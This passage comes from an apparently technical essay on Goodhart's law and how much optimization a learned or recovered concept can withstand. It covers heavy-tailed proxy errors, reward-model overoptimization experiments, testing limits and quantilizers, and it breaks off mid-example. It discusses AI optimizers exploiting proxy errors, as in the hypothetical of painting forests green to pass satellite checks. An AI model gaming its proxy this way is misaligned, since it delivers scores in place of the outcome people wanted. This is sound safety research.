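*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, need only selection, while the others involve an intervention or other agents with their own goals. In the paper's basic model, selection means permitting only the states whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. Bits of optimization measure this kind of selection.

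In **regressional Goodhart**, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise. States with very high scores tend to have both a high true value and noise that raises the score, so their true value is predictably lower than their score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

It is often mild, though. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 states. With a perfect proxy, the chosen state has a true value of 3.24 on average. If the proxy has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, this falls to

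3.24 / √(1 + σ²).

With σ = 0.1, the result is 3.22, so the noise barely lowers it. Even when the noise varies as much as the true value, the result is 2.29. The optimizer selects partly for favorable noise, but a harder search still finds better states.

In **extremal Goodhart**, selection moves the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the proxy was too simple. Suppose x litres of water benefit a plant by x − x²/100, and people have only ever given plants about one litre. An AI that learns "the benefit is x" is wrong by 1% at one litre. If it can supply any amount, it will pour on as much as possible, although the best amount is 50 litres and anything above 100 is worse than no water.

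The disagreement can also arise because the world works differently in the new region, even if the proxy was exactly right in the old one. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, whose relationship with height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The gas with a heat pump is a similar case.

Both kinds of error can have the same ε. A recovered temperature that is always slightly noisy is mainly subject to the regressional effect, and an AI can safely optimize it quite hard. A recovered concept that is perfect in ordinary cases but wrong in strange ones is vulnerable to the extremal effect. So we can't tell from a small ε whether more optimization will help or hurt.

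### Light and heavy tails

Regressional noise can also become a serious problem if very large errors are common enough. Kwa and colleagues prove results about when this happens, writing the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed, but financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a single day can account for much of a year's gain or loss.

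Suppose that V and X are independent and that the optimizer keeps only the states whose score exceeds a threshold t. Kwa and colleagues show two contrasting results as t increases:

- If the error has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected states grows without limit.
- If the error has a heavy tail and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to what it was with no optimization. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

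The heavy-tail result needs slightly more than the basic definition of a heavy tail, but common examples such as power laws qualify.

The table compares one error of each kind. V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The light-tailed error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. Its standard deviation is 0.87, which is smaller than the light-tailed error's.

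| Bits of optimization | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 6.5 | 1.86 | 0.77 |
| 9.9 | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| 19.9 | 3.50 | 0.03 |
| 29.9 | 4.35 | 0.003 |

At 3.4 bits of optimization, the two proxies are about equally good, so testing them only with weak optimization would give no reason to prefer one. At 20 bits, optimizing the first improves the world by 3.5 standard deviations, but optimizing the second achieves almost nothing, even though its scores have risen above 100.

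The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, a high score is much more likely to come from both being fairly high than from one being extreme, so high scores contain a good deal of true value. When the error follows the power law, doubling it from 5 to 10 makes it only 8 times rarer, which takes 3 bits of optimization, while raising the true value from its average to above 5 takes nearly 22. The optimizer therefore finds states with enormous errors and ordinary true values.

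A KL limit doesn't prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed proxy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. With the error in the table, for example, a policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This would increase the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.22 bits. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 would give the same increase with only 0.0004 bits. The true value doesn't change in either case. These are worst cases, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training with a KL penalty would usually find such a policy.

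These theorems matter little for a single yes-or-no latent, because its error can't exceed the difference in value between yes and no. They matter more when the proxy is an open-ended quantity, such as the number of happy people or the total area of healthy forest, and a misjudgement can make that quantity look enormous.

### When error depends on value

The reassuring result for light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every true value. Let V be normal as before. The proxy equals V plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and equals V otherwise. This proxy is unbiased everywhere, exact for all the best states, and light-tailed.

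To score 20 without noise, a state needs a true value 20 standard deviations above average. An ordinary state needs an error of only about 19, which is 9.5 standard deviations of noise. Both are extremely rare, but the second is far more likely, so nearly all the top scores belong to ordinary states. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of states scoring above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because the best states within the noisy range need the smallest error to reach the threshold. In both cases, searching harder eventually stops producing better states.

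Recovered concepts could easily have errors like this. An AI might judge the forests it has surveyed very accurately and the rest only roughly. A search for the healthiest forest would then tend to return an overrated forest that the AI had never surveyed. The natural-latent theorems don't guarantee that the error of a recovered latent is independent of the human latent, or of how good a state is.

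### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used scores because measuring the error directly would require knowing the true value of each text. If the scores have a light tail, the error very probably does too, since a heavy tail in the error would appear in the scores unless a heavy tail in the true value cancelled it out.

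They gave the models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), each 1,024 tokens long. Pythia's scores were approximately normal. Starling's were harder to interpret because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. Random tokens are mostly gibberish, so they also had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 shorter texts for Starling to score. Those scores looked approximately normal, and the upper tail, if anything, fell faster than an exponential.

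This is fairly good evidence about ordinary use, but 16,000 samples reach only about 14 bits into the tail. In the table above, the heavy-tailed proxy has failed by that point, so a sample of this size would probably reveal that kind of error, though it wouldn't reveal one that occurred only once in a million texts. To look further, Kwa and colleagues used the search algorithm mentioned earlier, which found a high-scoring text but no enormous scores. They point out that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a stronger search might still find enormous scores.

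### Optimizing against a learned proxy

Light tails don't seem to be enough in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimized a language model's answers against the proxies. The large model let them measure "true" quality at every stage without collecting human ratings. The true score at first rose along with the proxy score, but with enough optimization it began to fall while the proxy score kept rising.

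If the errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues' theorem would have predicted continued improvement. They think the best explanation is that the errors weren't independent, because answers that exploit a mistake in the small model may also have features that lower their score from the large one. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones don't. They don't settle which explanation is right. Dependence would make light tails much less reassuring for any proxy, including a recovered latent, whereas heavy tails might be a fault of particular models.

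Neither experiment optimized against a recovered natural latent, but a reward model, like a recovered latent, can be accurate on average over a base distribution and still make mistakes elsewhere. The results show that a learned proxy that is accurate on average can fail under ordinary amounts of optimization.

The reward-model experiments can't show how much optimization a recovered latent would withstand. A reward model predicts people's judgements about a text, and those judgements contain mistakes unrelated to translating between concepts. A model that learns to reward flattery, for example, may be reproducing its training data faithfully. A natural latent also has to satisfy mediation and redundancy, conditions these reward models didn't have to meet. Redundancy could make a latent harder to exploit, since an optimizer might have to change many parts of the world at once. The experiments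 also optimized text, while an AI that acts in the world can create states that no sampling procedure would have produced.

A direct test would need two models that make the same predictions about some observables. Researchers could recover a latent of one model from the other, measure ε, and select states by the recovered latent, using a known number of bits. They would then measure how the rate of disagreement changes with each bit, especially when the score also includes costs or other goals. If the rate grew much more slowly than 2ⁿ, that would be evidence that optimization doesn't strongly favor states where natural latents are mistaken. If it grew nearly as fast as 2ⁿ, as it did for the first four bits with Carol's coin, redundancy would offer little protection.

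### How much pressure a concept has to survive

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether small errors stay small under strong optimization, mostly without measurements. Abram Demski, in his clarifications of *The Pointers Problem*, treats Goodhart's law as the reason the problem is hard. He thinks an approximate value function is "almost never good enough" and that it has to be quite close before anyone should optimize it.

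Demski's standard for closeness requires the AI's estimate of the latent to have, in the human's view, a robust correlation with the truth. The AI can meet this standard with a different model from the human's. Demski gives the example of a brilliant psychiatrist whose judgement about depression you would trust over your own, although the psychiatrist's model of depression is very different from yours. If the AI's estimate differs from the person's, the AI may be right. The difficult requirement is robustness, since an ε measured under the base distribution shows only that the correlation holds there.

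In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training never produces a system that exactly satisfies its objective, even when that objective is correct, because the model is approximate, the data are limited and the optimization is imperfect. If they are right, the concept a trained AI pursues would differ from the one its developers specified, even if the natural latent were exact.

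Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) argues that strong optimization calls for a mathematician's level of precision. Very few random draws from a normal distribution exceed 4, but the highest of enough draws almost certainly does, so an optimizer can turn a tiny probability into a near certainty. Tiny changes in the target can also have large effects. If we draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499, our pick comes from the upper end 51% of the time with 10 draws, 93% of the time with 1,000, and practically always with 10,000. If we pick the number furthest from 0.501 instead, it comes from the lower end just as often.

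In this example, a small error completely changes which state the optimizer picks, but the resulting loss is small. Somebody who wanted the number furthest from 0.501 and got 1 instead of 0 would lose only 0.002. The two targets never differ by more than 0.002, so the error is small everywhere and the 2η bound applies.

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) accepts that most proxies break under optimization pressure and concludes that researchers should look for formulations that don't, which he calls "True Names". His example is a device that must not leak its secrets by radio. An engineer might ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, but an adversary could still extract information from more complicated statistical patterns. Suppose an internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio emits its square. The correlation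 is zero, yet each emission reveals 0.92 bits about the signal. If the engineer instead makes the mutual information zero, the adversary can learn nothing about the internal signals from the radio signal.

Natural latents could be an attempt to find something like a True Name for concepts, but the approximate theory allows small errors. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objects that real devices never have exactly zero mutual information, and that nobody could confirm that it was zero from a finite sample anyway. Another commenter replies that engineers always work within tolerances, and that a thick enough lead wall makes the leak negligible as long as the adversary isn't highly intelligent and resourceful. If a device leaks only 0.001 bits per signal but keeps using the same 128-bit key, 128,000 signals could be enough to reveal the whole key.

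A third commenter distinguishes two ways the device could fail. The engineers might overlook a pattern in a signal they know about, or they might not know a signal exists, such as vibrations from the electronics. A precise definition deals with the first problem, but it can only guide the search for unknown signals. The commenter thinks the strategy fails if it is meant to withstand unlimited optimization, but that precise definitions are still necessary because without them nobody could make a manageable argument that a system is safe. Wentworth's theorem about translation is similarly limited, because it concerns the parts of the world that both models describe and can't rule out surprises from elsewhere.

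Demski's side has a better answer to the worry about tiny leaks. The engineer in the radio example is trying to contain an adversary that examines every flaw, whereas the plan for AI is to build systems that are on our side and use their abilities to keep the plan on course. Such a system wouldn't look for ways to misread its own concepts. But it would have to be close enough to our side to begin with, and a search can select an overrated state even if nobody is trying to fool anyone.

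### People with imperfect values

If slightly wrong values always led to disaster under strong optimization, the same should be true of people. Someone who loves their brother has only an imperfect idea of what is good for him. It seems to follow that if this person became far more intelligent and powerful, they would eventually ruin his life by pursuing a mistaken version of his happiness. Most people would find that hard to believe, at least about themselves.

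Joe Carlsmith applies a similar argument to differences in values between humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is so fragile that a future lacking just one of boredom, contact with reality or consciousness could be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends sincerely endorse futures of endlessly repeated bliss or of perfect experiences in a simulation. If every small difference in values is catastrophic under optimization, these people are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a misaligned AI would be. Taken to its limit, the argument would give each of us reason to distrust everyone else, and even our own future selves if our values changed.

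Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a refutation, because human values might really diverge that much when people apply them to extreme cases. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, agree about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Still, he thinks the general argument is incomplete without an account of when and why the correlation between the right values and the slightly wrong ones breaks down. The extreme form of the argument is that a maximal proxy score gives no information about true value. For independent errors, this is true if they are heavy-tailed, but if they are light-tailed, a high score is still strong evidence of high true value.

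Another reply is that the well-meaning sibling wouldn't rate a trillion plans for their brother's life and carry out the top-rated one, because they know the plans at the top would mostly be ones they had misjudged. Someone who cares about their brother, and not about their own ratings, has a reason to avoid that procedure. In the heavy-tailed example, states with scores between 3 and 4 have an average true value of 1.35, while those above 100 average 0.03. An agent that knew how its errors were distributed would therefore choose a state with a score of 3 or 4 over one with a score of 100, even with no limit on its power.

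The best response is that this requires knowledge the agent may not have. The sibling can distrust a plan that looks too good, but an AI whose concept leaves out whether a dam will break has no reason to distrust its plans for cheap dams. There are also ordinary explanations for why people rarely ruin their relatives' lives by optimizing too hard. Evolution had a very long time to shape how we care for our relatives, who can usually object, and no human can search through a trillion plans. So the human case is decent evidence that imperfect concern for others can survive moderate increases in power, but only weak evidence about what happens under 40 bits of optimization.

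The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what would make a recovered concept safe. The sceptics about fragility have to assume that an agent can recognize when its concept is unreliable, while those who want True Names are trying to ensure that no such situations are within reach. Either condition would stop an optimizer from being drawn to the disagreement set, but a small ε alone guarantees neither.

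## How small the error would have to be

A recovered concept is safe if the optimizer's strength is limited and ε is small enough for that limit. A small ε alone isn't sufficient, because n bits of optimization can make the cases where the recovered and human concepts disagree up to 2ⁿ times likelier, but no more than that, even if the optimizer favors those cases.

### A formula for the tolerance

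Let L be the most that one disagreement can cost, and let b be the largest expected loss that people will accept. Three steps connect these to ε:

1. Under the base distribution, the best translation is wrong with a probability of at most ε/2, by Hellman and Raviv's bound.
2. With n bits of optimization, this probability rises to at most 2ⁿ · ε/2.
3. Each disagreement costs at most L, so the expected loss is at most L · 2ⁿ · ε/2.

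The expected loss therefore stays within b if

ε ≤ 2b / (L · 2ⁿ).

The right-hand side is the *tolerance*. Only the ratio of L to b matters. Suppose that mistaking a dead forest for a living one costs 1,000 times the acceptable loss, so people will accept this mistake one time in 1,000. The tolerance is then:

| Bits of optimization | Comparable search | Largest acceptable ε, in bits |
|---|---|---|
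| 0 | one random draw | 0.002 |
| 10 | best of 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | best of a million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | best of 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 100 | best of 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³³ |

Carol's coin, with a guarantee of 0.12 bits and an actual uncertainty of 0.041, doesn't even meet the first row.

Taking logarithms turns the condition into a sum:

log₂(1/ε) ≥ n + log₂(L/b) − 1.

An ε of 2⁻ᵏ gives k bits of *protection*, which have to cover both the optimizer's strength and the stakes. Making a mistake a thousand times more harmful uses up about 10 bits, the same as letting the optimizer search a thousand times as many states.

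The −1 comes from the factor of ½ in Hellman and Raviv's bound. Santhi and Vardy explain in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* that Alfréd Rényi had earlier proved the bound without that factor, which would require one more bit. Their own bound on the error probability is 1 − 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the conditional entropy, and it is much better for a latent with many possible values. With 1,024 equally likely values, Hellman and Raviv's bound is a useless 500%, while Santhi and Vardy's is 99.9%, which is exactly right. But below 1 bit of entropy, where every useful tolerance lies, Hellman and Raviv's bound is lower.

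### What a constant factor costs

A constant factor in a theorem reduces protection by a fixed number of bits. Converting a stochastic latent into a deterministic one loses about 11 bits with the first constant proved in Lean, 1,771, and about 7 with the later constant, 96. A constant near 2 would lose only 1. A concept accurate enough for best-of-10,000 before the conversion is guaranteed afterward only up to best-of-104 if the constant is 96, or best-of-5 if it is 1,771.

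These losses matter, but they occur only once, while each further bit of optimization halves the tolerable error. Going from 20 bits to 50 therefore requires an error about a billion times smaller. A better constant would matter most for weak optimizers, where 7 or 11 bits is a large part of the total.

A better AI model can't fully make up for a vague human concept either. Bob could use X₂ as his latent, and X₂ leaves H(Λ′ | X₂) bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Any bound that holds for every mediating latent is therefore at least as large as the redundancy error of her concept. If that error exceeds the tolerance, improving Bob's mediation can't bring the bound within it.

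### When the proxy is a score

The formula counts every disagreement as equally bad, which suits a yes-or-no latent. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse proxies that give a numerical score. They measure the proxy's error by e², its average squared error on answers from the unoptimized language model. They measure the resulting harm by *regret*, which is how far the expected true score of the policy in use falls below that of a good comparison policy.

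For best-of-N, their limit on regret has two terms. The first falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows in proportion to e√N, where e is the typical error, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the proxy badly overrates. They also construct cases in which regret grows at about this rate. Since n bits of optimization correspond to N = 2ⁿ, e must halve for every two added bits to keep the second term from growing. If scores run from 0 to 1 and people will accept a regret of 0.01, best-of-a-million needs a typical error of about 0.00001, leaving out constant factors.

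This agrees with the earlier formula, because for a yes-or-no latent, e² is the probability of disagreement, which has to halve with each bit. Huang and colleagues caution that average squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds may be too pessimistic for some proxies.

A cleverer algorithm can use the same proxy better, but only up to a point. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a case in which its regret is at least

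¼ · √(C · e²),

where C is the average density ratio of the comparison policy, for values of C from 16 upwards. A policy that uses n bits of selection has C = 2ⁿ. So nobody can guarantee results close to those of the best one-in-2ⁿ outcomes unless e shrinks in proportion to 2^(−n/2). This requirement comes from the ambition of the target, and an AI that only has to match a modest policy needs much less accuracy.

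### The same error with different data

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines AI systems that learn a reward function from data and then look for the policy that maximizes it. If the data cover every state and action, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward function with that error can produce a policy with high regret.

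A short calculation shows why coverage matters so much. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and the data give each combination a probability of at least d. If the average error is at most e, the error at any one combination is at most e/d, since a larger one would push the average above e by itself. Adding up the discounted errors over time, a policy's total reward is off by at most e/(d(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor from earlier. By the same reasoning as for the 2η bound, the regret is at most

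2e / (d(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and d equal to one in a million, e has to be below 5 billionths of the acceptable regret. That might be possible in a small simulated world. But a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so the least likely has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and e/d can be enormous even if the reward function is very accurate.

High regret is possible when the data hardly ever include what a bad policy does. Suppose the rewards are scaled so that an error never exceeds 1, and everything the bad policy does has a total probability below e in the data. A learned reward function could be correct about everything else and give the highest reward to each of the bad policy's actions. Its average error would still be below e, and the bad policy would be optimal under the learned rewards. Painting dead forests green is such a policy if the training data contain almost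 no painted forests.

More careful data collection doesn't always solve this. If there are more than 1/e bad policies with no states or actions in common, any data distribution must give at least one of them a probability below e, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Covering one policy better leaves less probability for the others.

### Two coins

The protection that better evidence can give a concept depends on how often cases fall close to the concept's boundary. Two models of a coin give very different results.

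In Carol's case, the bias could be anything from 0 to 1. With batches of m flips, the proportion of coins too close to fair for a batch to show which way they are biased shrinks as 1/√m. A normal approximation gives a redundancy error ε of about 1.84/√m bits, which matches the 0.058 bits that Wentworth and Lorell calculated for 1,000 flips. Halving ε takes four times as many flips. Reaching 2⁻²⁰ bits would take about 3.7 × 10¹² flips per batch, or 118,000 years at one flip per second.

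Now suppose Carol knows that the bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, and each is equally likely. She is wrong only if a coin that favours tails gives more heads than tails, or the reverse, and for long batches this almost never happens. The formula for coin flips in *Non-Asymptotic Chernoff Lower Bound and Its Application to Community Detection* (2018) measures how much the two hypotheses overlap. Each flip multiplies the overlap by

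√(0.3 · 0.7) + √(0.7 · 0.3) ≈ 0.917.

Each flip adds 0.126 bits of protection, so another bit takes only eight more flips. After 1,000 flips, the overlap is about 2⁻¹²⁶. Adding up the exact probabilities gives an even smaller chance of error, about 2⁻¹³¹.

| Target for ε | Flips per batch, any bias | Flips per batch, bias of 0.3 or 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 million | 80 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 3.7 × 10¹² | 160 |
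| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 4.3 × 10³⁰ | 398 |

Even a narrow gap between the possible biases helps. If the bias is either 0.49 or 0.51, each additional bit of protection takes about 3,500 flips, but that number doesn't grow.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, prove that this pattern is general. Whenever there are finitely many possible states, each producing a different distribution of observations, the lowest achievable regret falls exponentially with the number of observations (unless one action is best in every state, in which case there is no regret). The rate depends on which actions are wrong in which states, but not on how bad the mistakes are or how likely each state was at the start.

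Their result also shows that an agent doesn't have to tell apart states that call for the same action. If the coin's bias were 0.3, 0.31 or 0.7 and Carol only wanted to bet on the more likely side, the rate would depend on how easily she can distinguish 0.31 from 0.7. She wouldn't need to distinguish 0.3 from 0.31, which would take about 12,000 flips per bit. A concept can therefore be vague in places and still be well protected, as long as the vagueness never affects what anyone should do.

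### Separated and borderline concepts

Researchers who study classification have formal names for these two situations. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives both definitions. Let the answer be +1 or −1, and let η(x) be its average for cases that look like x, so that η(x) = 0 means the case could go either way. (This η is unrelated to the error limit in the 2η bound.) A *weak margin* requires

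P(|η(X)| ≤ δ) ≤ C · δ^q for every δ > 0,

for some positive C and q, so that nearly undecidable cases become rarer as δ shrinks. A *hard margin* requires |η(X)| to exceed some fixed δ in every case, apart from a set of probability zero. Carol's original coin has a weak margin with q = 1. The coin with a bias of 0.3 or 0.7 has a hard margin, because |η| is always 0.4.

Convergence rates for classifiers match the coin example. In *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin*, Yang, Shafaei and Lan (2026) note that error typically falls only as a power of the amount of data under the weak condition, but can fall exponentially under the hard condition. They propose an intermediate condition and use it to prove nearly exponential rates for a method that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours. So a concept can be well protected without a completely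 empty gap. For coins with a weak margin of exponent q, another bit of protection takes 4^(1/q) times as many flips, which is four times as many for q = 1, twice as many for q = 2, and only 19% more for q = 8.

There is some evidence that ordinary visual categories are well separated. *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* (2018) trained a network to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, then blended images of the two. Blends between 30% and 70% dog looked unrealistic, which suggests that few real photographs lie near the boundary.

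But the researchers made those blends themselves, and an AI could too. The huge exponent therefore protects people only if the optimizer can't create a borderline case. An optimizer that can only select from existing coins needs about 131 bits to find a misleading batch from the 0.3-or-0.7 coin, but one that can bend the coin until it is fair gets a misleading batch half the time.

Even without any intervention, the figure of 2⁻¹³¹ depends on the gap being completely empty. Suppose one coin in a million is fair. The side that comes up more often in one batch of a fair coin's flips is independent of the other batch, so ε can't fall below about one millionth of a bit, or 20 bits of protection, however many flips Carol makes. An exception she would probably never encounter therefore removes more than 100 bits of protection.

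### When borderline mistakes are cheap

The tolerance formula assumes that every disagreement could do as much harm as the worst one. Near a boundary, this is often much too pessimistic. Suppose Carol bets a dollar at even odds on a coin's next flip, choosing the side that came up more often in the previous 1,000 flips. If the coin lands heads with probability p, betting on the less likely side costs her 2|2p − 1| dollars on average compared with betting on the other side, which is almost nothing if the coin is close to fair.

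An optimizer that chooses the coin to maximize Carol's loss has to compromise. She hardly ever chooses the wrong side of a very biased coin, and although she often chooses the wrong side of a nearly fair one, the mistake barely matters. The worst choice is a bias about 0.012 away from one half, which costs her only about 1.1 cents per bet on average. This limit holds however many bits are used to choose the bias, because no coin gives a larger average loss.

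Borderline cases are dangerous when a small difference in the facts makes a large difference in value. This happens under a rule that requires spending a fortune to save anything classed as alive and nothing on anything else. If value declines gradually as a case becomes less clear, an AI can safely misclassify the cases in the middle.

### Where temperature, life and happiness might fall

Wentworth and Lorell don't put a number on the error for temperature, but we can estimate it roughly for two chunks of 10²² molecules each, about half a litre of air, treated as an ideal gas of single atoms. At equilibrium, the average energy of the molecules in each chunk gives the temperature to within a few billionths of a degree.

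Their example is the yes-or-no question of whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. If every temperature between 0 and 100°C is equally likely, knowing one chunk leaves about 10⁻¹⁰ bits of uncertainty about the answer the other would give, which is only 33 bits of protection. The temperature itself is far better protected, because the chance that the two chunks give readings a full degree apart is about 2 to the power of −5 × 10¹⁶. These figures assume equilibrium, so in practice the chance of a draught or a heater matters far more.

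The same calculation puts a low limit on the protection for facts about dogs. Wentworth and Lorell suggest using sets of 1,000 or 10,000 random dogs as the parts of the world. If there are a billion dogs, the largest possible sets contain 500 million each. For a question such as whether most dogs prefer one food to another, where the true proportion could be anything, even those sets leave about 0.00008 bits of uncertainty, which gives less than 14 bits of protection.

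No one has measured ε for concepts like "alive" and "happy", so what follows is conjecture. "Alive" probably resembles the 0.3-or-0.7 coin most of the time. Nearly every dog or tree people come across is clearly alive or clearly dead, and many separate signs agree about which. But dying takes time, and if a person spends ten minutes of an 80-year life in a state observers would disagree about, about one moment in four million is borderline. That limits the protection to around 22 bits. Technology can also create borderline cases. Before ventilators, a person's heart stopped soon after their brain did, so hardly anyone had to decide whether somebody with a beating heart and a dead brain was alive.

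"Happy" looks more like the coin that could have any bias. People's moods seem to vary continuously, with no obvious gap between happy and unhappy, and it is hard to get more independent evidence about how one person feels at one moment. A face, a voice and a spoken answer are only a few readings, and all of them can be wrong for the same reason. A mistake about somebody who is almost happy probably does little harm. Errors about the boundary between conscious and unconscious fun are more worrying, because even if that boundary is sharp, people have very little evidence about where it lies.

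### Why testing can't certify the error

Testers could try to show that the error is small by checking the translation on many ordinary cases. If they draw k cases from the base distribution and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/k. To show that it is below 2⁻⁵⁰, they would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ cases without a mistake, which would take 107 years at a million cases per second.

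The people who supply the right answers would also have to be almost perfect. If they made one mistake in every 10,000 cases, those tests would produce around 340 billion conflicts, and somebody would have to work out who was wrong in each. If a person and an AI made the same mistake, the tests wouldn't reveal it.

More generally, testers who want protection against n bits of optimization need about

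3 · (L/b) · 2ⁿ

cases. For the forest, with a ratio of 1,000, this means checking 3,000 cases for every state that best-of-N would search. The testers always have to look at more of the world than the optimizer does. An AI that can build an unlikely state directly doesn't have to search for it, so the testers' position is even worse.

Testing what the optimizer actually chooses takes far less work. If 3,000 of its choices contain no mistakes, its error rate is probably below 0.1%, no matter how many bits of optimization it uses. But the result doesn't carry over to a stronger optimizer, or to the same one with new options. The test works well only when testers can notice mistakes and reverse them. A painted forest, for example, would pass any test that relies on the satellite image. If one mistake could cause permanent harm, running the optimizer to test it is dangerous.

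The failures also begin without reliable warning. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know how many samples best-of-N can draw before drawing more does harm, especially for an individual prompt. Maier and colleagues argue that without a mathematical description of the gap between the intended objective and the learned one, nobody can distinguish a harmless gap from one that leads to collapse under strong optimization.

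### What a proof would have to supply

Direct observation can't establish a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so researchers have to derive it from the structure of the system, usually by multiplying larger probabilities that they can measure. If each of five independent checks fails once in 1,000 cases, all five fail together once in 10¹⁵ cases, a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Testers could confirm each failure rate with a few thousand cases.

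The difficult part is showing that the checks are independent. If a common cause disables all five checks once in a million cases, the protection is about 20 bits, and adding a sixth check makes no difference. So the proof also has to show that common causes are rarer than 2⁻⁵⁰, which brings back the original problem unless a physical or mathematical reason rules them out. Similarly, for a concept with a gap, the proof must show that the gap is empty and stays empty when the AI acts.

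A proof would also have to limit the mediation error of the AI's own latent, and samples are not enough for this either. Someone who tested Bob's noisy channel a billion times would almost certainly miss the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that it copies its input, and would conclude that his constant mediates perfectly. To find the copying hypothesis, they would have to examine Bob's model, which contains it explicitly. A large neural network may not represent its hypotheses in a form that anyone can read.

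Physics provides much of this for temperature, through the conservation laws and molecular collisions described earlier, and the number of molecules gives the size of the remaining error. But the proof would cover only a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, and someone would still have to show that the AI can't open the container. Happiness has no known laws on which to base such a calculation.

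## Limiting the optimizer instead of the error

If researchers can't make the error ε small enough for a powerful optimizer, they can weaken the optimizer until their ε is small enough. Each bit of selection they remove doubles the error they can tolerate, but also removes some of the benefit people wanted from a powerful AI.

### Sampling from the top fraction

The simplest restrained optimizer is the quantilizer. It needs a proxy and a trusted base distribution over actions, such as a model of what a human would do. It then takes three steps:

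1. Rank the actions by their proxy scores.
2. Keep the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, a quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches maximization. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ uses n bits of optimization. Jessica Taylor proposed the method while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

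The main result bounds a quantilizer's expected harm at 1/q times that of the base distribution. The bound holds for any harm that the proxy leaves out, as long as the harm is never negative. The proof is the same as for the disagreement set, since the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does.

Among methods that guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the costs are, quantilizers achieve the highest expected proxy score. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the guarantee would fail when that action was the only costly one. This limits the probability each method can give an action, and the expected proxy score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get their maximum probability.

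Suppose the recovered latent is wrong about one plan in a million and q is 1/1,000. Even if all of those plans have top scores, the quantilizer picks one of them at most one time in 1,000, while a maximizer could pick one every time.

This protection reduces performance more when good plans are rarer. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the quantilizer's choices average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, a moderate loss compared with 4.95 for the top millionth. But if only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in a million, because the limit applies to good plans as well as bad ones.

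### Choosing the fraction

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in a form that helps with choosing q. If the proxy never understates a plan's true value and overstates it by k on average under the base distribution, then the average true value of the quantilizer's choice is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

In the example, suppose that a misjudged plan costs 1,000 standard deviations of proxy score. Since one plan in a million is misjudged, k is 0.001. With normally distributed scores, the guarantee is:

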